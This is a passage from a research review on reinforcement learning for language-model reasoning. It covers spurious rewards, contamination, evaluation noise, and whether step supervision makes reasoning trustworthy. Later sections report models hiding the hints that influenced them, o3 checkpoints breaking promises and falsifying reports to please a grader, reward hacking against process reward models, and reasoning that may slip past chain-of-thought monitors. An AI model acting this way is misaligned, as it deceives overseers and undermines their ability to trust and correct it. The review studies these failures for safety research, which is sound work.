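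During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. A falling average can therefore hide gains on individual problems. These gains could still be sharpening, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, compared with 8% if training raises the rate to 1%.

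As *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, sharpening can also make long solutions possible, because errors compound over the steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model now solves a problem that looked out of reach without having learned any new kind of step, and whether that counts as new ability is partly a matter of definition.

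The choice of task explains some of the disagreement. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pre-training had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Standard mathematics tests do not meet the first condition for most current models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pre-training and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K.

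Researchers can interpret the same numbers differently. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, although others cite a rise at $k = 256$ as evidence of new ability. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state detected reasoning errors about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 internal features linked to reasoning emerged only during training. Those features may have been present earlier but too weak to detect, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

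### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to carry much information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| A solution earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
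| its answer matches the untrained model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards clearly worked better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

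Shao and colleagues first pointed to this model's tendency to write Python code, which it does in 65% of its solutions even though nothing runs the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. After training, the share with code rose above 90%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 100% would have added only 11.5 points, so writing code more often explains little more than half of the gain from coin-flip rewards.

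The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping in GRPO. Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes would cancel on average. With the usual limit, clipping stops an upward push once the token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its starting value. For a token that starts at 0.85, that threshold is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping stops only downward pushes on it. Likely tokens therefore become more likely, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

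### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest that the reported gains may come from memorized test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and asked them to continue. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
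| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Its training data almost certainly included many of the original problems, probably with solutions.

To test on problems the model couldn't have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten operations and trained on 700 of each length. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that memorised problems caused the gains on MATH-500. But random arithmetic also differs from competition problems in other ways, so the experiment doesn't rule out the explanation based on coding habits. *Checking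 the Checkers* (2026) lists general model strength as another possible explanation and describes the question as open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Random-reward training seems to strengthen whatever behaviour the prompt already brings out.

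When a method has been tested only on Qwen2.5-Math, a large gain over the base model is weak evidence for the reward used in training. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers improved accuracy by less than eight points more than rewarding answers at random. Comparisons between two methods on the same base model are more reliable, since both benefit from the same memorised problems, but one method may be better at getting the model to recall them. The near tie between RAFT++ and GRPO is fairly convincing because Xiong and colleagues also found it on a Llama model. PURE's results come only from Qwen2.5 models, and PROF-Both beat GRPO on two Qwen models but lost to it on Llama. A random-reward control, a second model family and a test released after the model would each make such results easier to trust.

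### Noise, weak baselines and unequal compute

AIME scores are noisy because each problem is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points and varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC23. Moving the same model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests.

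Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions. Several had started from DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. They found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, despite reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR did improve, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025. In a separate comparison, its lead on AIME 2024 was 9.0 points with one attempt and 0.2 with ten, the pattern expected from sharpening.

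Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made real gains on larger tests, but the gains often vanished on new problems. One of them, Oat-Zero, improved from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 and from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Its Minerva Math score doubled from 17.3% to 34.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the Minerva problems in Wu and colleagues' test, so memorised test problems can't explain all the gains from correct rewards. Supervised fine-tuning on larger models' solutions carried over better to AIME 2025, though the models trained this way also had a stronger teacher.

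Understating the starting score inflates a gain, as noise can. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most under-reported the accuracy of the untrained model. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly measured baseline. The reported baselines were usually too low because of unsuitable prompts, sampling settings and answer formats, which developers can fix without training.

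"Spurious Rewards" is one of the seven. If the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 64.3%, as Hochlehnert and colleagues report, instead of 49.4%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2. Xiong and colleagues' untrained score of 23.6% for the same model also looks low, because Hochlehnert and colleagues' scores on the same three benchmarks average 36.9%. These corrections are rough because test settings differ between the studies. They hardly affect Xiong and colleagues' comparison of RAFT++ with GRPO, which doesn't depend on the untrained score.

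A fair comparison between methods has to count every sampled solution, including those that never contribute to an update, because counting only training steps leaves out the compute used to generate discarded samples. DAPO keeps sampling until it has enough problems with both right and wrong solutions, which took three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms in Yue and colleagues' experiments. DAPO had the highest pass@1 on the training problems, at 31.4%, but it scored 26.5% on the test problems, below the 28.1% of RLOO, which used far fewer samples. Chen and colleagues' weighting method also discards many problems after sampling solutions to them.

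## Whether supervising steps makes reasoning trustworthy

Developers may want to supervise steps for safety as well as accuracy. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both argue that feedback on steps trains a model to reason in ways people can follow and approve, while feedback on results rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer. Lightman and colleagues add that supervising steps may improve safety without reducing performance. Neither team tested the safety benefits directly.

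### The case for step feedback

Step labels are expensive because a person has to understand each step before labelling it. For example, developers can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power use and chip area, but judging each design decision would take an expert. Uesato and colleagues also see a benefit in this requirement, because annotators will tend to approve steps they can follow, whereas a reward for results can favour a strategy nobody understands. Their own data only faintly support this. Extra training on final answers cut their fine-tuned model's final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2% and raised its trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%, but the rise was not significant.

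Their second argument concerns *tampering*, which means influencing the feedback instead of doing the task better. Suppose users rate an assistant's replies from 0 to 1, and an ordinary reply gets 0.7. A reply that nudges the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy gets only 0.5, but it raises the ratings of the next ten replies to 0.9. The eleven ratings then total 9.5, compared with 7.7 without the nudge, so training on total satisfaction favours the nudge. Training that rewards each reply only for its own rating favours the ordinary reply.

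Many step rewards don't have this protection. Uesato and colleagues' method did, because it treated each step as a separate episode in which the model wrote 96 candidates and continued from the one the PRM scored highest. Later methods usually sum the rewards, so a step can gain from its effect on later scores. Rollout labels also lack the protection because they depend on outcomes. The tampering argument therefore applies best to human judgments of single steps.

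An *alignment tax* is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because their PRM chose right answers more often than their ORM did. But they didn't train a solver on the PRM's scores, and later attempts to do so had mixed results.

Lightman and colleagues caution that their result may not extend beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to differ less in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad method can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report. Step feedback may therefore matter more for safety in those tasks, where researchers have tested it less.

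### Correct, readable and faithful

The safety case depends on three properties of written reasoning. The steps can be correct, and people can find them readable. They can also be *faithful*, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as corresponding to the reasoning that actually produced the answer. A solution can have some of these properties without the others:

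| Solution to the class problem | Correct | Readable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, worked out line by line | yes | yes | yes |
| A, written to fit a remembered answer | yes | yes | no |
| B, from a real misunderstanding of "twice as many" | no | yes | yes |

Step labels mainly indicate whether each step is correct, and they depend on the annotators' skill. OpenAI accepted annotators who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions.

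The labels also measure readability to some extent, since PRM800K's instructions required an acceptable step to be easy to verify. Uesato and colleagues published an example of a trace error in which the arithmetic is right and the solution correctly concludes that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" is nonsense. But even when every step is approved, people may not be able to follow the whole argument. Lean checked every step of the Fermat proof, which is too long for a person to read through.

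Step labels don't test faithfulness, because the grader sees only the problem and the written solution. If one model works out the answer 16 and another remembers it and writes the same solution to fit, both get the same labels. STaR's rationalized solutions are a real example of the second case, since the model wrote them with the answer in view. Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

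### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers can test one aspect of faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning trace mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the study and partly repeats it.

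Suppose a model normally answers 16 to the class problem, but answers 12 after reading that a professor believes the answer is 12. If it writes solution C and doesn't mention the professor, its reasoning is unfaithful. A step grader would reject C because halving the class is wrong. If the professor had said 16 and the model had written solution A to match, the grader would find no error. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Unfaithful reasoning may therefore be most common when the steps contain no errors for a grader to find.

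Chen and colleagues also examined outcome-based reinforcement learning. According to Young, this training made the models' reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer it suggested, and the faithfulness rate is

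$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Young measured this rate in two ways. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other used keyword rules to accept any trace with a matching phrase, and three other models to judge the rest.

| Group of answers | Claude judge (%) | Keyword rules and three judges (%) |
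|---|---|---|
| All models | 69.7 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |
| Hints citing an expert | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hints citing the model's earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is also nearly twice what Anthropic found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Comparisons within a study are more informative than any single rate, and this one suggests that reasoning models disclose influences much more often than non-reasoning models do.

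Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since a model that changes its answer at random will sometimes land on the suggested option. One of Young's hints only reordered the options, and 186 switches followed it. If chance caused a similar number for every kind of hint, it would account for over a quarter of the 650 switches that followed a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer. That could explain part of the low rate for those hints.

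Reasoning models usually write long working before a shorter final response. A keyword search found references to the hint in the working in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final response in only 28.6%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though final responses may omit the hint because they are brief. Either way, a grader that reads only the final response will miss many influences that appear in the working.

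*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

Some models can now solve fairly hard problems without writing any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes tests of this by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model probably doesn't need written steps for GSM8K problems, so the steps it does write may not show how it reached the answer.

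### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model may also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

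$$R(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't})$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users' preferences. The documents need to present these preferences as conflicting because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may treat that as what users prefer too.

The team at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more than earlier ones did, while preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

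In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. In the documents, either the grader wanted honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion (%) | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. Documents saying that the grader favored completion therefore changed little, while documents saying that it favored honesty led the model to keep its promise most of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

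Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, with no comparable run using step rewards, so it doesn't show whether step graders would increase or reduce reward-seeking. A more accurate grader would leave a model less to gain from pursuing a high score instead of doing the task. But a PRM is still a grader, and a model can learn what it rewards. PURE's models found ways to score well with their PRM without solving problems. This is reward hacking, but it isn't direct evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can learn it as a habit without representing a grader at all.

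The study also shows that step labels can't always distinguish a model that reasons soundly to get the right answer from one that does so because the grader rewards it, since both can write identical steps. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

### Rewarding visible reasoning or leaving it alone

Some researchers would rather not reward visible reasoning, because they want to use it to oversee models and training pressure can make it less informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe reading a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour as a promising but fragile safety method. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They ask developers to consider how their decisions affect this method, but do not ask them never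 to reward reasoning.

Such monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness. A trace can leave out much of how a model chose its answer and still reveal that the model plans to edit the tests. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

OpenAI uses this method, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an important part of the company's safety strategy. By contrast, DeepSeek's language reward for R1 acted directly on visible reasoning, although it concerned readability, not the correctness of the steps.

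Supporters of step supervision want to correct solution B, while opponents may prefer to leave it as it is, because an overseer can use a faithful record of a misunderstanding to see what went wrong. The better choice depends on how the text will be used. Proof P is valid however the model found it, so a developer who needs sound proofs has good reason to grade the steps. If an agent has access to important systems, knowing what it intends to do may matter more than knowing whether each line of its reasoning is correct.

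Reasoning may become less informative even if training doesn't reward it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, based on two imperfect indicators, one of which is how well models reason without writing out their steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

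Developers could try to serve both aims by grading the steps of the final solution and not rewarding the longer working that precedes it. But the same model writes both, so training on the solution may still change the working.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning for being informative instead of for being correct. Their objective uses *mutual information*, which for a trace $c$ and an output $y$ is

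$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm is positive when the trace makes the output more likely. The method needs no step labels and doesn't train against a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. But solution B leads to the answer 16 as clearly as A does, so this reward doesn't favor A's correct steps over B's false one.
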